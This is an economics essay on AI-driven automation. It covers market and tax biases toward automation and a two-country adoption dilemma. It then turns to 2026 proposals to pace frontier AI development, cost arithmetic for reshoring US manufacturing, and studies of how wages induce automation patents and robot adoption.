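
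In *The revolution need not be automated*, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that markets can favour the wrong one of two competing approaches. (Acemoglu is an economist at MIT; Restrepo is the economist who later modelled wages after AGI.) They wrote in 2019, well before today's AI, but their reasoning does not depend on what AI can do in a given year. Investors prefer the approach that is already ahead, which puts it further ahead. Economists call this path dependence. A few large companies with business models built around automation pay for most AI research, so automation starts with the lead.

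Taxes also favour machines over workers, since governments tax labour and subsidise equipment through tax breaks, interest deductions and accelerated write-offs. Suppose an hour of labour costs $20 before a $4 payroll tax, and a machine that does the same work costs $22 before $2 of tax relief. The firm buys the machine because it pays $20 instead of $24, but the country uses $2 more in resources to get the same work done.

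Both mechanisms can operate even if replacing workers is not the better technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that earlier waves of automation came with new kinds of work. Farm machinery displaced a large part of the American workforce, but growing industries needed clerks and factory workers. They want governments to direct AI research towards new tasks for people. For example, teachers could adapt lessons to each pupil, skilled nurses could treat patients with AI support, and workers could use augmented reality in high-precision manufacturing.

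Policy can do more when automation's own cost advantage is small. If a well-equipped cleaner costs $12 a room and a robot $11, a tax change worth a little over $1 makes the cleaner cheaper, and later research may shift toward the option the tax favours. If the robot costs $2, the government has to pay $10 a room for as long as it wants cleaners, or ban the robot. Path dependence matters most where the gap is small, but Barnett and colleagues in effect predict that it will be large in nearly every job.

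In July 2026, Acemoglu thought AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade, as Guggenheim reported in *AI's Economic Reckoning* (2026). That is a high figure from an economist known for doubting AI's effect on productivity, but it is far from full replacement.

Drago thinks a market for AI that assists workers can grow to compete with the market for automation. Workers who fear for their jobs will pay for AI that keeps them useful, and because there are far more workers than employers, companies that sell to workers will get more feedback and improve faster. Drago recognises that workers can buy these tools only while they have wages. If many lose their jobs first, they won't be able to pay for the tools that might have saved those jobs. Drago also relied on AI agents being clumsy in 2025. Agents have since improved, which weakens that part of the reply and makes the warning about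 timing more urgent.

### Adoption as a game between two countries

Suppose two countries sell the same goods, and each government decides whether to let its firms automate quickly or hold them back. A country that automates gains g from cheaper production but loses h through lost wages and social disruption. If only one automates, it also takes sales worth s from the other. In this invented example, g is 4, h is 6 and s is 5, in billions of dollars a year, and zero is the outcome for each country if neither automates.

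| | B holds back | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0, B 0 | A −5, B +3 |
| **A automates** | A +3, B −5 | A −2, B −2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by automating and nothing by holding back. If B automates, A loses 2 by automating and 5 by holding back. So A automates whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each loses 2, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to rival AI companies and countries.

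The gain from automating, whatever the other country does, is

g + s − h

which here is 4 + 5 − 6, or 3. If the harm were less than 4, automation would be worthwhile even without a rival, and nobody would want an agreement to prevent it. If the harm were more than 9, each country would hold back even if the other went ahead. Competition drives both countries into something neither wants only when the harm lies between 4 and 9.

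Much therefore depends on s. For hospital care and haircuts, which are not tradable, s is close to zero, so foreign competition gives a country little reason to automate them. For cars and memory chips it can be large, but it is still smaller than the value of the lost sales, because people in the country that holds back can buy the cheaper imports, and workers who lose their jobs may find other work.

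Barnett and colleagues expect the losses from falling behind to be more than any country could bear. They also think full automation is desirable, which amounts to saying that h is smaller than g and there is no dilemma. Barnett was less optimistic earlier in 2025. Drago quotes his guess of a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. Mechanize answers that governments already redistribute income on a huge scale and would continue to do so. If they did, h might be small. Drago replies that workers whom nobody needs would have little power to insist on redistribution.

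Firms have even more reason to automate than governments do, because a factory owner who replaces workers keeps the gains and bears little of the social harm. A government that wants to limit automation therefore has to restrain its own firms before it can bargain with other countries about theirs.

A treaty can change the result if cheating is risky enough. A country that secretly automates while its partner complies gains 3, so to deter cheating, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty has to be more than 3. With a penalty of 10, inspectors have to catch cheats more than 30% of the time. If the only penalty is that the partner starts automating too, deterrence depends on how fast the partner finds out. The cheat gains 3 a year until then and loses 2 a year afterwards, so over ten years, cheating is worthwhile only if it goes unnoticed for more than four. The calculation fails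 if a short lead is enough to keep the customers permanently.

Some agreements would be easier to verify than others. Inspectors can watch a handful of data centres where companies train frontier models, but they would find it much harder to tell whether thousands of firms had replaced their purchasing clerks with software that is already on sale.

Border charges can work without a treaty. Suppose 4 of the 5 in lost sales come from the home market of the country that holds back, and 1 from other countries. If that country taxes automated imports heavily enough to keep its home market, a rival that automates alone gets 4 + 1 − 6 = −1. If the rival still automates, the country loses only 1 by holding back, compared with 2 by automating too. Both countries now do better by holding back. But if only 2 of the 5 come from the home market and 3 from elsewhere, automating alone still brings a gain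 of 1, and the dilemma returns. Border charges are therefore more useful to a country with a large home market than to one that depends on exports. Customs officers would also need a way to tell whether a robot or a person sewed a shirt, and the calculation leaves out the higher prices that shoppers would pay.

### Forecasting automation and wanting it

RethinkX's reasoning is similar to that of the game, in which anyone who abstains gives the advantage to those who don't. It predicts that cheap machine labour will come because the economics favour it and because many companies and countries are developing it at once, so none of them can stop it alone. RethinkX nevertheless insists that this forecast is not an endorsement. Who gains from cheap machine labour, how to protect people and which uses to ban remain open choices.

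This answers the complaint that talk of inevitability is an excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't make the forecast right. One of RethinkX's own examples, the Montreal Protocol, fits poorly with the forecast because it removed a technology from use rather than just sharing out its benefits. If governments can ban particular uses of AI, as RethinkX accepts, then they can partly decide how much human labour AI replaces.

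RethinkX's other example supports its case better. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to 2 miles an hour in towns and required someone to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. By RethinkX's account, the law held back the British car industry for some 31 years while France and Germany advanced. Britain eventually adopted cars anyway, but lost industry because of the delay. Barnett and colleagues accept that such delays are possible. For a worker of 40, or a government planning its industry over 20 years, a long delay to automation is nearly as good as preventing it.

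*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, makes a similar case without disputing that the outcome is inevitable. Its example is the British Empire, which India, Canada and Australia would all have left sooner or later. Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, whereas India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. On this view, faster automation leaves society less time to adapt, and people who speed it up should defend the speed rather than claim they had no choice.

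### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories feared that if AI automated AI research, it could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a joint slowdown, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

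The more than a thousand insiders who signed the letter agreed with Barnett and colleagues that no company could stop by itself. Unlike Barnett and colleagues, they thought that companies could slow down together if someone verified the slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that some experts want a deal modelled on nuclear arms control.

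Nolan also reports that during that summer Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and government officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A government can evidently hold back the most capable models at short notice when companies on its own territory control them. It has much less control over Chinese models that anyone can download, which Axios reported were catching up.

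In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that independent evaluators work inside each AI company with much the same access as employees. AI companies in democracies would also agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators matter most for the game above because they would let rivals check that a company was keeping its promise. Amodei thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

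The political scientist Dave Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but did not agree that companies should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A joint slowdown would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead.

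*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and measures to pace the most advanced development. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Amodei still calls halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

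Anthropic also acted alone when it delayed pretraining its next model from November to January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, could extend the delay if safety and security work had not gone well enough by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

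The pretraining delay may have little effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Research continues while pretraining stops, so the next model starts late but from a better position. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

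Waiting periods do more in the same model, because companies would have to wait again after each improvement. Lifland reports these median delays:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's voluntary trial, if it continued) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposed law) | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

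Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so their figures don't independently confirm his. The project also favours a much longer pause than Amodei does, and Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. Still, if they are even roughly right, the proposed measures would delay the automation of desk work by months, and the year or two that Amodei hopes for would require much stricter rules.

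Lifland argues that making advanced AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries. No such agreement exists. All these proposals also concern new models and the danger of losing control of them, not jobs. Even if every company stopped training new models tomorrow, a manufacturer could keep replacing clerks and designers with the models already on sale.

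## Why might a high-cost country need automation to rebuild industry?

An American factory pays about seven times as much for an hour of work as a Chinese one, so it cannot match the Chinese price if it needs as many hours to make the same product. Robots can reduce those hours, which is a reason to want them in factories even if governments are able to keep them out. In 2025, members of the US government made this argument part of their case for tariffs.

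### The advocates

Vance (2025), in *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, called cheap labour "a crutch" that inhibits innovation. He argued that American firms had relied on it by moving factories abroad and hiring immigrants. He said productivity had stagnated in nearly every country that imported a lot of cheap labour, including Canada and the UK, but he gave no evidence that one caused the other.

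Vance wanted a tariff wall around important industries such as cars, combined with advanced robotics and cheaper energy, so that firms could make things at home at competitive prices without paying Americans less than Chinese or Vietnamese workers. He expected workers to gain from this, as he thought bank staff had gained from cash machines. He argued that the country needed factories and not just cheap goods, because places that make things become good at designing them, as designers and manufacturers share know-how and sometimes staff.

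Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNN, "We use robotics here. It's cheaper than cheap labor overseas," according to Axios' *Tech jobs, robots are Lutnick's vision for America's "manufacturing renaissance"* (2025). When a CNBC presenter pointed out that wages were lower abroad, Lutnick answered that robots could now do the work. His opponents at the Democratic National Committee reproduced that exchange in *Trump's Commerce Secretary*.

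Howard Lutnick told CBS on 6 April 2025 that the "army of millions and millions of human beings" putting tiny screws into iPhones was the kind of thing that would come to America. His next words were "It's going to be automated", as Confino (2025) reported in *Howard Lutnick says he hopes Trump's tariffs will eliminate China's 'army'*, so he was not promising millions of assembly jobs. 404 Media's *A 'US-Made iPhone' Is Pure Fantasy* quotes him at greater length, saying that American mechanics, electricians and air-conditioning specialists would look after the machines.

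Later that month Lutnick told CNBC that Apple CEO Tim Cook was waiting for robotic arms that could do the work at the necessary scale and precision. The transcript in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Lutnick We Will See The "Greatest Resurgence Of Domestic Car Manufacturing* also shows that Lutnick did not want every industry back. He expected other countries to make the low-value goods and sell them to Americans cheaply.

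Many firms expect that returning factories would employ far fewer workers. Nearly half of the firms in a CNBC survey thought that moving production to the United States would double their costs, according to investingLive's *Trump tariffs unlikely to bring manufacturing back to U.S., CNBC survey shows* (2025). Of the firms that would consider moving, 81% would rely mainly on automation rather than hiring.

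Manufacturers also complain that they can't find workers. In *Robots could boost US manufacturing as America races to keep pace* (Compton and Curto, 2026), Heather Carroll, an executive at Path Robotics, says the United States needs automation to expand its industry because workers are scarce and China is adopting robots faster. Path Robotics sells robots, so it gains if factory owners believe her. Anyone can use arithmetic to check Lutnick's claim that robots at home can beat cheap labour abroad.

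### A product that costs $100 abroad

Suppose a foreign factory makes a product for $100. Materials cost $60, capital (the product's share of the buildings and machines) costs $15, and 5 hours of labour at $5 an hour cost $25. A factory in a high-cost country uses the same materials, machines and hours but pays $30 an hour. Its labour costs $150, so its product costs $225. The government would need a 125% tariff to make the import equally expensive.

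Now the home factory buys a machine that does 4 of the 5 hours of work and adds $20 to the capital cost of each unit. Labour falls to $30 and capital rises to $35, so the product costs $125. A 25% tariff is now enough, which is a much more realistic policy. The United States announced a 145% tariff on Chinese goods in April 2025, but Kearney's *2026 Reshoring Index* (2026) puts the rate that importers actually paid that year at 27% to 30%.

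The foreign factory has no reason to copy the machine, because it would spend $20 to save $20 of labour (4 hours at $5 an hour). The machine's break-even wage is $5, so it saves money only in the rich country, which lets automation narrow the gap.

It disappears if the machine gets cheaper. At $10 a unit, the home factory's cost falls to $115. But the foreign factory now saves $10 by automating too, so its cost falls to $90 and the gap is $25 again.

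| Who automates | Home cost | Foreign cost | Tariff needed for equal prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $225 | $100 | 125% |
| Home only, machine costs $20 a unit | $125 | $100 | 25% |
| Home only, machine costs $10 a unit | $115 | $100 | 15% |
| Both, machine costs $10 a unit | $115 | $90 | 28% |
| Foreign only, machine costs $10 a unit | $225 | $90 | 150% |

Lutnick's slogan therefore proves less than he wanted. If robots are cheaper than cheap labour overseas, manufacturers there will want them too, and Chinese manufacturers are already buying them in large numbers. The home factory then has to automate just to stop the gap from growing to $135, and it still can't match the foreign price without help.

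When both factories use the same methods and pay the same for materials and machines, the only difference left is labour:

cost gap = hours of labour left in each unit × difference in hourly wages

If both factories use the same machine and each product still needs one hour of labour, a $25 difference in hourly wages leaves a $25 cost gap, whatever the machine costs. A machine that left only half an hour of labour would cut the gap to $12.50. If a $10 machine did all 5 hours of work, both factories could make the product for $85, and the one nearer the customer would have lower freight costs.

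### When the gap is too large to close without machines

The first row of the table depends heavily on how much labour the product contains. With the same methods in both countries, the extra cost of producing at home, as a percentage of the foreign cost, is

extra cost = labour's share of the foreign cost × (home wage ÷ foreign wage − 1)

In the example, labour is 25% of the foreign cost and the home wage is six times as high, so the extra cost of producing at home is 25% × 5, or 125%. If labour were 2% of the foreign cost, the extra cost would be 10%. A small tariff would cover that, and production could return without new robots. The rival country's wage matters just as much. Against a country that pays $15 an hour, a product with a 25% labour share would cost only 25% more to make at home.

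Some high-technology products pass this test easily, at least for final assembly. Kearney estimates that this stage accounts for 1% to 2% of the cost of an AI server and 4% to 5% of the cost of an ordinary server. Even if all of that were wages, and the home wage were six times the wage abroad, assembling at home would add at most 10% to the cost of the AI server and 25% to the cost of the ordinary one.

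But making the parts takes labour too. Suppose the $60 of materials in the example includes 3 hours of suppliers' work at $5 an hour. If the suppliers also move to the high-cost country, their labour costs $75 more per product. The product then costs $300 without automation, and $200 if only the final factory automates. A country that wants the whole supply chain at home has to automate the suppliers as well, or accept a tariff of 100%.

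The hour of labour that remains after automation may also cost more than each of the four hours the machine replaces. Lutnick told CNBC that technicians in automated plants would start at $80,000 or $90,000 a year. A salary of $80,000 is about $40 an hour, and basic pay is two thirds of what an American manufacturer spends on labour, so the full cost is about $60 an hour. If a technician works the remaining hour, the automated product costs $155 instead of $125, and the tariff has to be 55%.

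The Reshoring Initiative, which campaigns to bring production home, surveyed 249 American manufacturers for its *2026 Reshoring Survey Report*. About two thirds of respondents rated technicians and maintenance workers very difficult or worse to hire, while unskilled workers were comparatively easy. This weakens the argument that worker shortages justify automation, because robots would replace some of the workers who are easiest to hire and increase the need for technicians and maintenance workers. Carroll's industry is a partial exception, because welding is a skilled trade that a robot can take over.

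Where ordinary production workers really are scarce, the shortage has the same effect as a higher wage. If the home factory had to offer $40 an hour instead of $30 to fill its jobs, the $20 machine would save it $140 a unit instead of $100.

A tariff also has to cover every country that can undercut domestic producers. If the government taxes only one foreign country's goods at 25%, and a second country can make the product for $110, importers will buy from the second country. Of the firms Kearney surveyed in March 2026, 75% had switched from China to other low-cost countries, and only 20% had looked at producing more in the United States.

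### What it would cost to make electronics in the United States

In October 2026 the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a trade body for technology businesses, published estimates of how much production costs would rise if ten real products were made wholly in the United States. The estimated increases range from 41% for televisions to 152% for smartphones, with laptops at 93% (Nordqvist, 2026, *Making electronics entirely in the US could raise costs*). The CTA commissioned the modelling and carried it out with Kearney, a consultancy.

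The model compares how companies source each product today with two alternatives. In one, American factories make both the components and the finished product. In the other, they only assemble it, mostly from imported parts.

| | Components and assembly in the US | Assembly only |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the retail price of a smartphone | 38% to 76% | 17% to 33% |
| Investment needed for all ten products | $185 billion to $230 billion | $16 billion to $19 billion |

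The retail figures are lower than the 152% because the model assumes companies pass on only part of the extra cost. Assembly alone needs about a twelfth of the investment but causes nearly half of the price rise. It also leaves the country dependent on foreign screens, chips and batteries.

How to interpret the results depends on how much automation the model assumes, which Nordqvist does not report. In the $100 example, producing at home costs 125% more with foreign methods and 25% more with the machine. If the 152% for smartphones assumes the methods that Asian factories use now, it is a good argument for automating. If it includes the best available robots, then automation can't bring smartphone production home without a very high tariff.

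The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) also has an interest in high estimates, because it campaigns for changes to trade policy and they help its case against forcing production home. It had already made this case in *Landmark Study Shows Bringing All Tech Manufacturing Back to U.S. Not Feasible*, which describes a study it commissioned from Kearney. That study concluded that moving all technology manufacturing from China would take $500 billion and more than ten times the workforce. CTA considered moving it to allied countries feasible.

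Kearney's own index supports the same conclusion, although it is hardly independent evidence. It compares the cost of making a laptop and a smartphone in the United States with the cost in China, Vietnam, India and Mexico. Making them in the usual countries of origin was cheaper, even with American tariffs included. In 2025, US imports of computers and electronics rose by 29% and domestic output by 2.8%.

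### Total cost of ownership

Harry Moser, who runs the Reshoring Initiative, thinks companies overestimate how much they save by producing abroad. In *The 9-Step Roadmap to Reshoring Success* (Moser, 2026), he urges manufacturers to ask where total profitability is highest instead of where labour is cheapest. His method, total cost of ownership, adds every other cost of buying from a foreign factory to the factory's price.

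Kroll's *Container Fill Time Key Unlocking Competitive US Manufacturing* lists several costs of importing: tariffs, ocean freight, extra staff to manage the supply chain, having the buyer's money tied up during five weeks at sea, and the risk of late delivery. Poor quality can add to these costs. One manufacturer in the Reshoring Initiative's survey had gained customers who found that reworking faulty imported parts cost as much as ordering good ones locally.

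Suppose freight on the $100 product costs $8, and managing the foreign supplier costs $4. The product spends five weeks at sea, and the buyer keeps three months of extra stock in case of delays. At 10% interest, financing the goods in transit and the extra stock costs about $3.50. Rework and late deliveries cost another $4.50. The import's total cost is then $120.

Adding hidden costs of 20% to the foreign price would nearly close the gap for the automated home factory, whose product costs $125, but would do little for the factory without the machine, whose product costs $225. The product with only 2% labour costs $110 to make at home, so its buyer should already be buying locally and may not have compared the full costs. With these hidden costs and a sixfold wage difference, home production is cheaper without automation whenever labour is less than 4% of the foreign production cost.

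Only 40% of the manufacturers of finished products in the survey used total cost of ownership to compare suppliers, up from 30% a year earlier. Better accounting alone could therefore probably bring back some production.

The same survey shows why it won't be enough for much of the rest. Contract manufacturers, which make parts to order for other firms, named price as a main reason in 94% of the orders they lost to imports. Half of those that had lost orders said the winning price was at least 30% below their own. If an American part costs $100 and the import $70, the import's hidden costs have to reach $30, or 43% of its price, before the American part is the better buy. These firms are not typical of all industry, since about half make metal products, but the Reshoring Initiative would have a strong incentive to report a smaller gap if it found one.

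Only 33% of surveyed makers of finished products thought that AI and automation would make American industry competitive enough by 2040 to halve imports. The Reshoring Initiative suspects that more would have said yes if they had expected the United States to train enough workers and to use tariffs or a weaker dollar to close the cost gap with other countries.

### Suppliers, skills, energy and scale

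A lower price abroad can have causes other than high wages at home. One American maker of metal components said in the survey that its customers could buy finished Asian products for less than it paid for raw materials. Automating would not solve that problem. In the $100 example, a home factory that paid $105 for its materials would lose even if its labour and machines were free.

Tariffs can make this problem worse. If the home factory imports its $60 of materials and the 25% tariff applies to them too, its cost rises from $125 to $140, while the imported product costs $125 with the tariff. In the survey, 57% of contract manufacturers said the 2025 increase in steel and aluminium tariffs had made it harder for them to compete with imports.

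Electronics firms depend on having suppliers nearby. Kearney found that much of the computer production that left China for Mexico seems to have been final assembly, and that many circuit boards and mechanical parts still come from China. TechSpot's *HP and Asus are moving PC production back to China* (2026) reports that both companies had moved some production back by late October 2026. Rising component prices had made computer companies look for savings, which they could find in China's established supply chain. An automated assembly plant in Ohio would still depend on suppliers overseas.

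Skills are also slow to rebuild. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how production workers learn things about a process that researchers elsewhere can't see. Tesla puts its engineers' desks on the production line for this reason. This supports Vance's point that design follows manufacturing. It also means a country that has lost an industry can buy robots more easily than the knowledge to run them well.

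The summary of *Reshoring Gains Ground in Defense and Advanced Manufacturing* (Coates, 2026) identifies labour costs as the constraint on reshoring in general. The exceptions are defence, where the government is the customer, and industries such as semiconductors that get federal support, because somebody has agreed to pay the higher cost of domestic production. However, Alexandra Segers, a consultant writing in the same magazine, finds that companies choosing a factory site no longer look at the workforce first. The supply of electric power now decides whether many projects go ahead.

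These views are more compatible than they seem, because wages influence whether a company considers a high-cost country at all, while power, land and suppliers determine whether it can build there. Automation makes high wages less of an obstacle, but it can make building harder because the factory needs more electricity and more technicians.

Rebuilding American industry would also be expensive. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that building enough capacity to replace imports of key strategic goods would cost $2 trillion, about 6% of annual national output, according to Axios' *What it would take to rebuild U.S. manufacturing might* (2026). That excludes worker training, infrastructure and energy supply. Annual investment in American manufacturing is already two to three times its pre-pandemic level, but Kearney, another consultancy, found that capacity had grown by only 1.5%, though some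 of the new factories are not yet running.

Automation makes sales volume more important, because a factory can send workers home when orders are low but must keep paying for its machines. If the home factory in the example sells half as many units as it planned, its capital cost per unit doubles. This raises the cost of the product by 7% without the machine, from $225 to $240, and by 28% with it, from $125 to $160. A new factory with few customers may therefore be unable to use the methods that would make it competitive, while an established foreign rival with worldwide sales can.

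The owner also has to believe that the tariff will last as long as the machine. In the Reshoring Initiative's survey, 57% of manufacturers chose uncertainty as their main difficulty with American trade policy, far more than chose anything else. At full volume, the automated factory breaks even with a 25% tariff. If a later government removes the tariff, the factory loses $25 on every unit it sells at the import's price.

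## Do higher wages and scarcer workers make firms automate?

A factory that pays $30 an hour can save money with a machine that would lose money in a factory paying $5. Its owners still might not automate, because they might lack the cash or move production abroad instead. When Vance describes cheap labour as a crutch, he assumes that firms without it will innovate. Economists use the term "induced automation" for automation that firms develop or adopt because labour has become more expensive or scarcer.

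Developing a machine and adopting one are different decisions, usually made by different companies. For example, a robot maker in Japan designs a better gripper, and a bakery in Ohio buys it. A rise in wages can boost purchases of a machine only until every firm that can use it has one, but inventions can build on each other for much longer. Inventions can also spread between countries. If high German wages lead to a better welding robot, a Chinese factory can buy it too.

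### Why a plain correlation proves little

Countries with high wages tend to have many robots, but they also have more engineers, bigger factories and easier access to credit, which all help firms automate regardless of wages. Robots can also affect wages. They may raise pay by making a firm more productive, or lower it by replacing workers.

*The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey* (Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun, 2024) reports that only 4.8% of workers at firms that import robots earn the minimum wage, against more than 40% of employees overall. This doesn't show that high pay led those firms to buy robots, because most of them are large, and large firms both pay more and can more easily afford robots.

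Researchers therefore look for changes in labour costs that firms did not cause, such as a new minimum wage, a labour reform in a foreign market, the end of a migration programme or a flood. They compare firms that the change strongly affected with similar firms that it barely affected.

### Wages and the invention of machines

Most factories don't design their own machines, so a machine maker's incentive to invent depends on the wages its customers pay. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, used this link to measure how wages affect patents.

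Hémous and colleagues first had to decide which patents count as automation. They classified whole categories of technology rather than single patents, because a patent for a robot may not use the word "robot". They searched about 268,000 machinery applications at the European Patent Office for terms such as "robot", "numerical control" and "labor", and worked out how often each category used them. Under their main definition, a category counts as automation if more than 48% of its patents contain such a term, which puts it in roughly the top 5%. Every patent in that category then counts as automation, wherever in the world it was filed. The method will misclassify some patents, but it passes a sensible test, since American industries that used more automation-heavy machinery lost more routine work between 1980 and 1998.

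Next they calculated a separate wage for each inventing firm:

customers' wage = sum over countries of (country's weight for the firm × wage in that country)

The weights are based on where the firm patented its machinery between 1971 and 1994, adjusted for the size of each economy. Firms have to pay for a patent in each country, so they normally patent only where they expect to sell. The wages are hourly labour costs in manufacturing in 41 countries from 1995 to 2009, with separate figures for low-skill workers (who did not finish secondary school) and high-skill workers (who have a degree).

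Hémous and colleagues compared machine makers whose customers faced different changes in low-skill wages. Suppose a firm's markets are weighted 50% to the United States, 30% to Germany and 20% to Japan, and wages in the three countries are similar. If low-skill wages rise 10% in Germany alone, the average low-skill wage paid by the firm's customers rises about 3%. The average barely changes for a competitor that sells mostly in France. The study covered 3,236 firms, which together produced just over half of the world's automation patents in machinery, and allowed two years for a change in wages to show up in patents.

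Hémous and colleagues found an elasticity of 2 to 5, meaning that a 1% rise in low-skill wages leads to 2% to 5% more automation patents. The machine maker in the example would file 6% to 15% more. Its other machinery patents, for things like lower energy use or better reliability, would hardly change. This is the best reason to believe that wages are the cause, since a boom in demand for machines should have raised both kinds of patent. The effect was also somewhat larger when they used only foreign wages, which the firm's own circumstances are less likely to influence.

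In a harsher test, they gave each country the wage history of a randomly chosen country and repeated the analysis 4,000 times. Random histories rarely produced an effect as large as the real one. The low-skill result remained statistically significant at the loose 10% level in eight of the nine versions of the analysis.

Higher wages for high-skill workers discourage the invention of automated machines about as strongly as higher low-skill wages encourage it. The machines need people to program, run and maintain them, so they become less attractive when technicians are more expensive. This complicates the necessity argument, because technicians as well as assemblers usually earn high wages in a high-cost economy. If both wages rise by 1%, the combined estimates range from 0.6% fewer automation patents to 2.4% more, depending on the version. Invention seems to depend mainly on how expensive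 low-skill workers are compared with high-skill ones. Paying Lutnick's technicians $80,000 a year would weaken the incentive to automate that assemblers' wages create.

### What happened when German labour became cheaper

Germany provides a test in the other direction. Between 2003 and 2005 it introduced the Hartz reforms, a series of labour market changes that economists credit with raising employment and reducing labour costs, especially for low-skill workers. If expensive labour leads to automation, cheaper German labour should have discouraged companies that sold machines to German factories.

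Hémous and colleagues studied machine makers outside Germany because the reforms could have affected German companies in many other ways. After the reforms, automation patents at foreign firms that depended more on the German market fell relative to those at firms that depended on it less, and relative to the same firms' other machinery patents. A government that holds wages down to help exporters may therefore slow the invention of machines that would have helped those exporters later, although the size of that loss is hard to judge from one set of reforms.

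Evidence from American minimum wages also suggests that higher wages encourage automation. Nain and Wang (2025), in a research brief for the Cato Institute, studied minimum wage increases between 1987 and 2017, which averaged 13.4%. Firms based in states with larger increases applied for more automation patents over the next two years, but not for more patents of other kinds. The same was true of firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. Small firms in manufacturing and in the information sector, which includes software, accounted for the rise. Cato campaigns against minimum wages, so it has a reason to publicise this result. But Hémous and colleagues also found a positive effect of minimum wages, using a different method and data from several countries.

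All these studies count patents, and many patents never lead to a machine that anyone buys. Hémous and colleagues' data also stop in 2011 and cover only machinery, so we can learn little from them about how software companies decide what to invent.

### Wages and the purchase of robots

*Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence on robot adoption. It links confidential census records to customs data for 1992 to 2021 and counts a manufacturer as a robot adopter from the time it first imported an industrial robot. The sample covers roughly 240,000 single-site firms, according to *Top AI economist who found 'significant and disproportionate impact' on entry-level jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

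Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared firms in adjacent counties on opposite sides of a state border, because states with high minimum wages differ from other states in many ways. These firms hire from much the same pool of workers and sell in much the same local economy, but face different minimum wages. Where the minimum wage was 10% higher, robot adoption was 8.4% higher relative to the average. Other versions of the analysis gave about 8%.

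An 8% rise relative to the average is much smaller than a rise of 8 percentage points. If 1% of firms would otherwise have adopted robots, a 10% higher minimum wage raises the share to 1.08%. Among 240,000 firms, that means about 190 adopters in addition to the original 2,400. If 5% would have adopted them, the share rises to 5.4%. In both cases, nearly all firms facing the higher wage still do not adopt robots.

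The true response may be larger than these figures. A minimum wage directly affects only the lowest-paid workers, and the average American manufacturing worker costs far more than the minimum. If a 10% higher minimum raised a plant's total labour bill by only 1%, an 8% rise in adoption would be a large response to a small increase in costs. Customs records also miss firms that buy an imported robot from an American dealer, and a sample of single-site firms leaves out the big carmakers, which have many plants and use a lot of robots.

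Researchers have asked the same question about China, Turkey and Germany. *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China* (Fan, Hu and Tang, 2021) compares neighbouring cities on either side of provincial borders. Akgunduz and colleagues studied Turkey's sudden 33.5% minimum-wage rise in 2016, comparing firms that had many minimum-wage workers the year before with firms that had few. German researchers, whose work Lichtenberg describes briefly, studied Germany's first national minimum wage, which began in 2015.

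| Country | Change in the minimum wage | Effect on robot adoption |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1992–2021 | 10% higher | About 8% higher, relative to the average |
| China, 2004–2007 | 10% higher | Negligible |
| China, 2008–2012 | 10% higher | 0.11 percentage points higher |
| Turkey, 2016 | 33.5% rise | No significant effect overall, but a rise among medium and large firms |
| Germany, 2015 | Introduction of a national minimum | Strongest response in plants with many workers doing simple, routine manual tasks |

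The Chinese effect of 0.11 percentage points is about one extra adopter for every 900 firms. The effect was absent before 2008, which fits the break-even calculation, because when wages are far below the cost of a robot, a 10% rise still leaves them far below it. As Chinese wages rose and robots improved, more firms probably came close to the point where a further rise would lead them to automate.

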